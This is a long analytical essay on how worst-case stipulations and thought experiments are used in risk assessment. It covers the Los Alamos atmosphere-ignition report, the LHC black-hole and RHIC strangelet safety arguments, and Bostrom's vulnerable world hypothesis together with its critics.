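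Stoner and Swartwood's own example is very fanciful. A huge seven-footed creature with a snout comes out of a spaceship and asks for directions to the library, because it wants to understand an American television series. Readers are asked whether we may kill and eat it to find out whether it tastes good. Stoner and Swartwood expect them to say no without difficulty. Anyone who says no and also believes that only humans matter morally has to give up one of the two views.

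By contrast, Stoner and Swartwood criticise Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. On a Monday, he would choose agony the next day over mild pain on Wednesday. Most readers call him irrational, but it is very hard to imagine having his preferences, so Stoner and Swartwood don't think readers should be confident in that judgement. They add that most Americans today also find it hard to imagine having been born into slavery, which happened to millions of real people.

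Stoner and Swartwood consider the objection that cases like these produce data about a fantasy world, as if a scientist pointed an electron microscope at cartoons of insects. They reply that a case is meant to reveal a conflict between two things the same person believes, not to produce data. Another objection is that trolley cases exclude moral expertise, since a wise person would notice something the author had left out or find a third option. Stoner and Swartwood agree that such expertise matters in real life, but they don't think a person needs it to discover that her own beliefs are inconsistent. They also agree with Shue that nobody should base policy or institutions on imaginary cases like the ticking bomb.

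Their defence depends on readers judging the case that the author described. If a reader condemns the siblings because she expects them to be hurt, her judgement doesn't conflict with the principle that harmless acts are permissible. The example then fails the third condition, even though she is confident in her answer. Stoner and Swartwood don't discuss the experiments on disbelief, but the sibling story supports their view that strangeness isn't the main problem. Nothing in the story is physically difficult, yet most students couldn't believe its ending. The creature from the spaceship is far stranger, but readers have no experience of such creatures to make them doubt what the author tells them.

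## Burning the atmosphere and black holes at the collider

Physicists have used worst-case stipulations to answer questions of fact. They take something people rely on to prevent a disaster, assume it fails, and calculate whether the disaster would then happen. If it wouldn't, nobody needs to know how likely the failure is, because people are safe either way. Unlike in the virus story, the physicists don't stipulate the disaster itself, so the answer isn't fixed in advance.

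### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made it hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to react with one another, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until it reacted too, and the reaction might spread across the world. Three of the project's scientists, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, wrote up the calculations in a 1946 report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints part of their summary.

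The calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere compared the rate at which nuclear reactions add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air's electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is so transparent. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. If the loss is greater at every temperature, the burning dies out however hot the bomb is.

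Several quantities were uncertain, and the scientists exaggerated the danger wherever they were in doubt. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the scientists assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched. They gave every reaction the yield of a particularly energetic one, 17.7 million electronvolts. They also assumed that this energy stayed where it was released, although fast particles would carry some away.

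The losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature, but the margin narrowed as the temperature rose. At about 116 billion degrees, the losses were only roughly twice the gains. The gains would have exceeded the losses if nitrogen were three times as reactive as the scientists assumed, but the reactivity they assumed was already implausibly high.

A bomb was also very unlikely to heat enough air to that temperature. It would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material with perfect efficiency and put all the energy into the air, but at most 1% of a bomb's energy was likely to be available to heat the air. In such a large mass of hot air, escaping light would also collide with electrons and take still more energy from them, which would extinguish the reaction.

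Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the atmosphere might conceivably burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed. Because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work highly desirable. Their worst-case analysis covered only whether the reaction would keep going. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

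The report contains no probability, but a figure appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project. She reported that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. Inside Science also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting odds of nearly three in a million.

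### Black holes that never evaporate

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together at energies of up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Some theories hold that space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and that gravity is much stronger than expected at very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the collider might make microscopic black holes.

Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by giving off the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, find the case for this very strong. Several different derivations give the same result, and quantum mechanics implies that a heavy object will decay into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. But nobody had observed the radiation, so Giddings and Mangano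 supposed that all these arguments were wrong and that the black holes lasted forever.

They next looked for places where similar collisions happen naturally. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. If they are protons, they have caused about 10²² collisions above LHC energies since the Earth formed. The collider would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in its whole working life, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of the collider's lifetime of collisions about 100,000 times. If the cosmic rays are iron nuclei, whose energy is divided among 56 protons and neutrons, the figure is still about 1,800 times.

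At the collider two protons meet head-on, so a black hole they create could be nearly at rest. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is hardly moving, so any black hole it makes continues in the same direction at almost the speed of light. The Earth's survival is therefore reassuring only if the Earth would have stopped a black hole moving that fast.

If the black hole has an electric charge, electrical forces slow it down. The Earth can stop charged black holes with masses of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun can stop much heavier ones, so the long survival of the Earth and Sun does count as evidence. A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity. It would have to travel through roughly 3 million kilometres of matter at the Earth's density to slow down, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter.

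Most of these black holes would start with a charge, which they should lose through a process that depends on quantum principles like those behind evaporation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole loses its charge but never evaporates. As a second worst-case stipulation, they assumed that this happens anyway.

They also assumed that the Earth's gravity would trap some of the collider's black holes, although most would be moving fast enough to escape, and that trapped ones would grow as fast as physics allows. With three or more extra dimensions, a black hole would still take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do serious damage. But with two extra dimensions, or one curved in a particular way, it might consume the Earth in roughly a few hundred thousand years, so those cases needed another argument.

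### What old stars rule out

A white dwarf is the remnant of a dead star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. It is dense enough to stop neutral black holes that would pass straight through our planet. If cosmic rays make stable black holes, some should have become trapped in white dwarfs and begun to consume them.

Giddings and Mangano now had to reverse some of their assumptions, because the worst case in a white dwarf is a black hole that grows slowly, not quickly as on Earth. An old star is evidence of safety only if a black hole would have destroyed it by now. So they assumed the slowest growth they could justify, and that all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons would.

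Even so, a suitable white dwarf would have collected more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years. With two extra dimensions, the black holes would have destroyed it within a few thousand years. With three, their longest phase of growth would have taken less than 80 million years. Astronomers know of several much older white dwarfs, including one that has about 1.17 times the Sun's mass and is around 2.5 billion years old. Giddings and Mangano chose stars with weak magnetic fields because a strong field would drain the cosmic rays' energy before they reached the surface.

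The two parts of the argument together cover every distance at which gravity might stop behaving unusually and follow Newton's law. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a trapped black hole grows too slowly to threaten the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is above about 15 ångströms, white dwarfs would have been destroyed long ago. The ranges overlap, so there is no distance at which the Earth could be in danger and white dwarfs could still exist.

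White dwarfs can't stop the heaviest black holes if there are four or more extra dimensions. The Earth is safe in those cases because the black holes would grow so slowly, but Giddings and Mangano looked for a further check in neutron stars. These are far denser and could stop such a black hole in less than a tenth of a millimetre. Neutron stars have very strong magnetic fields, which keep out most of the cosmic rays that matter. But some have a companion star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which would then fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetic field.

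If only a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, a typical pair of this kind would have sent about ten of the heaviest black holes into the neutron star over a billion years, and many neutron stars are older than that. The check is weaker if protons make up an even smaller share of cosmic rays, and Giddings and Mangano admit that it doesn't exclude every scenario.

They concluded that the black holes posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The collider has run without incident since then, but this adds little direct support for their conclusion, because even in the fastest scenario there would be no visible effect on the Earth for thousands of years.

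### How small a risk has to be

Giddings and Mangano didn't estimate a probability, but physicists who had assessed an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, gave figures. Kent objected to their claims about those figures.

The worry at RHIC was that the collider might make a strangelet, a clump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. If the strangelet was negatively charged and lasted long enough, it might attract nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. There were good theoretical reasons to think this wouldn't happen, but two groups also looked for evidence in space. Busza and colleagues relied on the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays, while Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars, since strangelets would destroy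 stars too.

Both groups derived upper limits on the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years. The table shows each limit multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Source of the limit | Highest probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
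| Busza and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, least favourable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The real risk could be far below these limits, and Kent thinks it is zero if current theory is correct. But he argues that anyone who presents a limit as reassuring enough should be willing to proceed even if the risk were exactly that high. Here Kent is stipulating a worst-case probability. Nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so he concludes that a limit of 1 in 50 million isn't good enough by itself.

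Some of the original reassurances were mistaken. Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, so at a risk of 1 in 50 million per run, the collider would be expected to destroy the Earth about once. Busza and colleagues at first described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they withdrew such remarks, improved their limits tenfold and said the theoretical arguments were convincing enough without these limits. Kent accepted this as a scientific response, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought authorisation again on the basis of the revised case.

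To estimate an acceptable risk, Kent started from a British rule about radioactive waste, which limited the yearly risk from certain events to one in a million. Such an event might kill about five people. Killing 6 billion is more than a billion times worse, so he divided the limit accordingly and got about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then counted future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, extinction now would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is roughly 10 million times today's population, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent concedes that the second figure won't persuade people who think killing everyone is little worse than killing almost everyone. They may well have been the majority in the surveys about Parfit's war.

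Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel assessing collider risks at CERN, which runs the LHC, called it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability by the world's population. But insurance depends on the same multiplication. Kent also points out that people usually treat a small chance of a huge loss as worse than a certain loss equal to the average.

A stronger reply is that Kent counts the possible harms but not the benefits. Research at RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. Kent grants much of this, but answers that benefits could justify a risk without making it negligible, and that the experiment's defenders had called the risk negligible.

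Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent compares this to an industry that kills 10,000 people a year without their consent and then points out that everyone dies eventually. To the complaint that his limits would halt science, he replies that he thinks more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have reduced the RHIC limits considerably.

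Kent's argument about the 120 deaths is convincing, because it requires only that people judge the same expected loss consistently. His figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is much less well supported. He extends one country's rule for nuclear waste to a different kind of activity, and few other activities could meet that standard. It is also hard to see how anyone could show that a risk was so small, since the proof would have to be extraordinarily reliable.

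### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this problem precise. When a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, and each possibility contributes to the total:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

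The vertical line means "given that". The report supplies only the first of these four quantities.

Suppose the argument looks excellent and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

P(disaster) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The table shows how the total responds to various improvements. Its last row assumes that either argument, if sound, would limit the risk to one in a billion, and that disaster would still have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if both were flawed.

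| Improvement | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1.001 in a million |
| A calculated risk one thousand times smaller | 1.000 in a million |
| Half the chance of a flaw | 0.501 in a million |
| A second, independent argument that is equally reliable | 0.002 in a million |

Refining the calculated risk achieves almost nothing here. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. The first term is then effectively zero, and the only question left is how far to trust the argument behind that figure.

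Even careful scientific work contains mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. If each of the roughly thirty steps in Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Kent misstated one of the limits in his article by a factor of two and corrected it in 2015.

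Giddings and Mangano oversimplified a calculation too. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the no-evaporation test for a proposed 100 TeV collider. They found that the earlier method understated the share of black holes that the Earth would trap, because it assumed that they all had the lowest possible mass. Under that assumption, they would have missed 30% to 50% of the trapped black holes at the 100 TeV collider. The error doesn't affect the conclusion about the LHC, because Giddings and Mangano had already supposed that the Earth would trap some black holes and asked what would happen next.

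The flaw in the RHIC argument was more serious. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone still alive would see an intact Earth even in a universe where such disasters are common. Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of when planets form to correct for this and put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

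Tegmark and Bostrom's limit was lower than the roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year that Dar and colleagues had calculated, so repairing the argument strengthened the case for safety. This is relevant to the quantity in the formula that is hardest to estimate, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a mistake in a paper about white dwarfs wouldn't cause black holes to form.

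Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how likely a disaster at the LHC would be if the safety argument were flawed, so they calculate how low that probability would have to be. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without an argument. The assumption seems less bold given that a disaster would also require the collider to make black holes that are stable, neutral and fast-growing. But that reasoning is itself an argument from physics, and it might share a flaw with the original one.

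If a report puts the risk at one in a billion and its argument has a flaw, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. With a more ordinary probability, it would be fair to object that the flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the report claims.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises another objection to the formula by asking whether taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost anything, provided the alleged catastrophe is big enough. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils because nobody can describe how either choice would lead to disaster. It is less clear what to do when somebody offers a barely credible mechanism.

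They also apply the formula to their own argument, which might be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right. The remaining 10% chance that the answer is one in a million still raises the combined figure to about one in 10 million.

### The failures nobody listed

A worst-case assumption lowers the second term of the formula by dealing with one way the argument might fail. Giddings and Mangano's work is a good example, and Ord and colleagues praise it for having several layers, each of which covers a failure of the ones before it. The first is that black holes evaporate. If they don't, they should at least keep their charge, so that the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, the ages of dense stars limit how fast they can grow. But the layers share some physics, and a mistake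 there could weaken all of them, as the war weakened all three defences in the virus story.

Suppose the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw consists of a 9 in 10,000 chance that the theory of evaporation is wrong and a 1 in 10,000 chance of some error that nobody has thought of. A physicist assumes that black holes don't evaporate and shows that no disaster follows, which removes the first part. If the unknown error would still leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the total falls from about one in a million to about one in 10 million. That is still a hundred times the report's original one in a billion, and a harsher assumption about evaporation wouldn't reduce it further.

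Ord and colleagues say that conservative estimates are not enough. Choosing the most dangerous value for every number in a model gives no protection if the model leaves something out, the underlying theory is wrong, or the arithmetic contains a mistake. They recommend having other people repeat the calculations and using different theories to estimate the same risk. They also suggest dividing the assessors into two teams, one of which tries to show that the experiment is dangerous.

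The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is a later example of an omission. American scientists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the relevant physics, but they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Assuming the worst about every reaction in their model would not have revealed the missing one.

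## Bostrom's world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make

The scientists at Los Alamos correctly concluded that a nuclear bomb wouldn't ignite the air. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if humanity had been less lucky in another way, and nuclear bombs had been easy to make.

Bostrom's story begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In reality, a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's version, it requires only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

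Szilard sees the danger at once and tries to keep the idea secret. Few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, which would spread the idea. With Albert Einstein's help he persuades President Roosevelt to act, as he did in reality, and Bostrom supposes that the United States then bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and students who have lost their careers try to guess the reason. Some guess correctly, and a few of them tell friends to show that they know. Even if no American talks, scientists abroad will make the same discovery.

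The government could try to remove the materials instead. It can't ban metal, because civilization depends on it. The police could confiscate window panes and batteries, but people would hide some, and broken glass would lie around for years. Meanwhile, people would begin to blow up cities. Bostrom expects the bombers to include extortionists, people seeking revenge, and people who only want to see what happens. In the version he calls optimistic, the survivors leave the cities and give up glass and electricity. They live with informers and frequent police raids, and the authorities may execute anyone who keeps the banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put a bomb together any more.

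### What Bostrom stipulates and what he predicts

With real nuclear weapons, there are several ways catastrophe might be avoided, and Bostrom's story rules out four of them. He rules out two by stipulating that the materials are neither scarce nor expensive. These stipulations have some basis in reality. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The main obstacle to private groups building bombs is the shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Nielsen (2025) reports in *ASI existential risk* that Taylor's remarks led at least two people to work out plausible home-made designs, which as far as anyone knows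 nobody has built.

Bostrom rules out the third route, secrecy, by predicting how people would behave. A reader can fairly object that physicists might keep the secret, whereas denying that glass and metal can cause a nuclear explosion would be fighting the hypothetical. Bostrom still has the stronger argument, because a single leak is enough. If 1,000 people know the secret and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 1 in 23,000.

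The fourth route is effective defence. Bostrom says the danger would end if somebody found an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, but he suspects this is impossible.

The story also depends on how many people would use the bomb. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and he thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. They wouldn't need to cooperate, since each could destroy a city alone. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. In a population of eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion people. The table shows how many people each bomber would have to kill for the total to reach 1.2 billion, if each succeeds once and their victims don't overlap.

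| Share of people who would use the bomb | Number of bombers | Deaths needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 15 million |

At one in a million, the story is believable if the bombs are large and the bombers choose cities. At one in 100 million, reaching the threshold would probably take an escalating war between states. Nobody has measured the share. Nielsen's best evidence that such people exist is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, though the cult's attacks killed only dozens. The case shows that a competent group can want mass death, but a single cult is little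 evidence of how common that wish is.

Bostrom's threshold is well below extinction. Easily made nuclear weapons would probably leave many survivors, so the story doesn't test the same thing as Parfit's total war. Bostrom also defines a version of his hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, but he thinks people would accept drastic measures to prevent much smaller disasters.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

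Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

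1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries think their vital security interests are at stake.
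3. People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

A technology can be a black ball even if it is harder to use than the bomb in the story. Bostrom imagines a bulky, low-yield nuclear device that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks most cities might survive its invention. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, civilization would probably last only a few years in the default condition, because one successful group would be enough to end it.

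A black ball can also destroy the world without anyone wanting to. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, whichever superpower attacks first escapes retaliation, so each has reason to attack out of fear of the other. In "worse global warming", billions of people each profit from doing a little damage, and together they heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. He also includes accidents such as the strangelet disaster that physicists considered at RHIC.

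### Why milder measures fail in the story

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe, the most obvious of which is to stop developing new technology. He thinks doing so is hardly realistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he supports slowing particularly dangerous work, such as research on using lasers to enrich uranium, while speeding up protective technologies. This delays the danger but doesn't remove it if destruction remains easier than defence.

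People's motives could change instead. But Bostrom estimates that the risk from easily used weapons would fall by only 5% or 10% if the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would want to use them, were halved, because nobody knows how many users a future weapon would need. Suppose 10,000 people want to use it, and the number needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the group would prevent devastation only if more than 5,000 people were needed, and the chance of that is only about 7.5% if the possibilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

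Other measures have similar gaps. Restricting materials works for uranium but not for glass. The threat of punishment deters ordinary criminals, but some members of the residual don't care if they are caught. Censorship can't stop someone from rediscovering the idea.

The remaining option is to stop every attempt before it succeeds. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how a state might do this. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers. When software detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs watch the officers. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person a year.

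He adds that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Staying within that ratio would require a very accurate system. If one person in a million is a plotter and the police catch them all, they could wrongly jail at most one innocent person in 10,000, which would still put 800,000 innocent people in prison worldwide.

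Policing within each country would not be enough if one country refused to take part. A government that protected its citizens' privacy might shelter the person who releases the germ, so Bostrom thinks other states would have grounds for complaint. He also thinks only effective global governance could reliably prevent the safe first strike, because in that case the states themselves are the danger. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could provide that governance by force.

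### From the story to a policy

If nuclear weapons were this easy to make and the default condition persisted, civilization would very probably be devastated. Even a reader who accepts this conditional conclusion needs four further claims to get from it to a case for surveillance in our own world:

- A technology of roughly this kind lies ahead of us.
- Milder measures would not contain it.
- We can't safely wait until we see it coming.
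- The surveillance and global governance would prevent more harm than they caused.

The story supports none of these claims about our world, because Bostrom stipulates the technology. The urn gives little support to the first claim, since we don't know what is in it, and having drawn no black ball so far is some evidence that black balls are rare. Bostrom says that arguing for the hypothesis isn't a main purpose of his paper. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

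Bostrom's case against milder measures is stronger, but it applies to using them as a defence against every possible black ball. A narrow measure may be enough for a particular danger. Bostrom himself suggests checking the backgrounds of some laboratory workers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

Bostrom argues that the Panopticon would have to exist before the dangerous discovery, perhaps in standby mode, because building it would take years. A laboratory might publish a paper one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. He also doubts that states would cooperate in time, because the superpowers knew for decades that they could destroy each other and still achieved only limited disarmament.

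He deliberately offers no verdict on the last claim. He writes that the paper says "almost nothing" about the possible downsides of surveillance and world government, because they are already well known, but he does mention several. A despotic regime could use the tags to prevent rebellion, and political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He also admits that stronger domestic control might make war between states more likely, since the bloodiest wars have relied on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

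Bostrom concludes only that the hypothesis gives us a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he gives no figure for that probability. His argument is more careful than the torture debate often was. Luban's warning about designing institutions around an artificial emergency still applies, though, because a government could easily adopt the tags without considering whether the hypothesis is true.

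### Friendly worlds and recipes for ruin

Nielsen praises Bostrom for raising the question without claiming to know the answer. He thinks most people working on science and technology have never seriously considered it and assume that no discovery will be disastrous. He calls this assumption the "friendly world hypothesis". In a friendly world, people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition continues.

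Bostrom's hypothesis could be false without the world being friendly. A world with a 30% chance that someone would discover an uncontrollable weapon, for example, would fit neither description. Nielsen prefers to leave this gap because he finds the two opposed positions more interesting than an exhaustive pair.

Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill perhaps more than 90% of people. He uses an imaginary planet to show why not knowing of any such recipe is only limited comfort. The planet's atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to expect one. Once they understand enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could ignite the sand, and the burning magnesium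 would release more oxygen from the air as it spread. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, so the planet may not work as described. But the story makes it easier to understand how a danger could go unsuspected than a general warning about unknown discoveries would.

It also weakens the reassuring argument that any arrangement of ordinary materials that could destroy the world would probably have arisen by chance already. Nielsen replies that arrangements occur in nature more or less at random, while somebody who understands the materials can look for the dangerous ones. This is why the cosmic-ray argument for the collider's safety needed natural collisions of the same kind, and why the same approach can't rule out every weapon that someone might design.

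Nielsen at first thought that only the laws of physics and the technology already available determined whether a recipe for ruin exists. He now thinks it depends on contingent facts too. A germ might cause a pandemic in one population and do little harm in another whose immune systems can already make antibodies against it, so a recipe can stop working if enough people become immune. Even in Bostrom's story, the number of deaths depends partly on how many people live in cities.

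In the 2025 essay, Nielsen considers the reply that society deals with new dangers as they arise. Governments did this with damage to the ozone layer, and he expects this approach to keep working for many problems. It works only if the early disasters are small and institutions have enough time to learn from them. If a technology went directly from harmless to catastrophic, there would be no small early disasters and no time to learn. His greatest fear is that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will greatly speed up the discovery of such technologies.

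In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is instead of whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't plausibly end humanity. By 1960 they perhaps could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources, and he thinks bioengineering has since put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups. This is a better question than a yes-or-no one because a society can become less vulnerable without first proving that a black ball exists. Nielsen's model is fire safety, on which the United States was spending over $300 billion a year as of 2014. It spent the money on things like safer materials and fire detection, and didn't try to invent matches that can't be used for harm.

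Nielsen agrees with Bostrom that safety often requires surveillance, but he wants technical limits that protect the people under surveillance even if the officials are corrupt. For example, a DNA company could check an order against a list of dangerous sequences while the order stays encrypted, and inspectors could use similar methods to verify facts about a nuclear warhead without learning its design. He calls the general goal provably beneficial surveillance, and admits that nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

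### Speculative threats and dangerous remedies

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that proposals such as the Panopticon could help create the dystopias they are supposed to prevent. Greater fears make stronger emergency powers easier to justify, and a threat to all humanity could be used to justify almost anything. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the Act supported a vast surveillance network. Nuclear weapons led the United States to let the president alone order an attack that could kill tens of millions. Cremer and Kemp add that the military agencies, technology companies and powerful states that would run a surveillance system are often the ones developing the dangerous technologies.

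They also reject the defence that Bostrom was only describing a hypothetical case. He published the paper in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and presented the idea in a TED talk that had over 2.5 million views. The box does include a condition, saying that civilization would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a *general* capacity to deal with inventions that let anyone cause mass destruction. But a busy official could easily miss this condition, and the paper discusses the surveillance system's benefits at much greater length than its dangers.

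Their account is unfair in places. They call extreme policing and surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", although he declines to say whether it would be desirable overall. They also say he considers it hardly realistic to discontinue certain technologies. In the 2019 paper, he makes that claim about stopping nearly all invention, and he recommends avoiding several specific lines of research.

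Cremer and Kemp are right that Bostrom could say more about bans. They cite a 1976 treaty against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that field. The treaty is good evidence that states can agree to leave a weapon undeveloped, but it is weaker evidence about easy nuclear weapons, because one person with a battery could make Bostrom's bomb, whereas only a government with a fleet of aircraft could change the weather over a battlefield.

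They would have citizens' assemblies deliberate on such measures before any government adopts them. That would help decide whether the remedy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, since the people wearing the tags would have a say. But the assemblies couldn't establish by vote whether a black ball exists.

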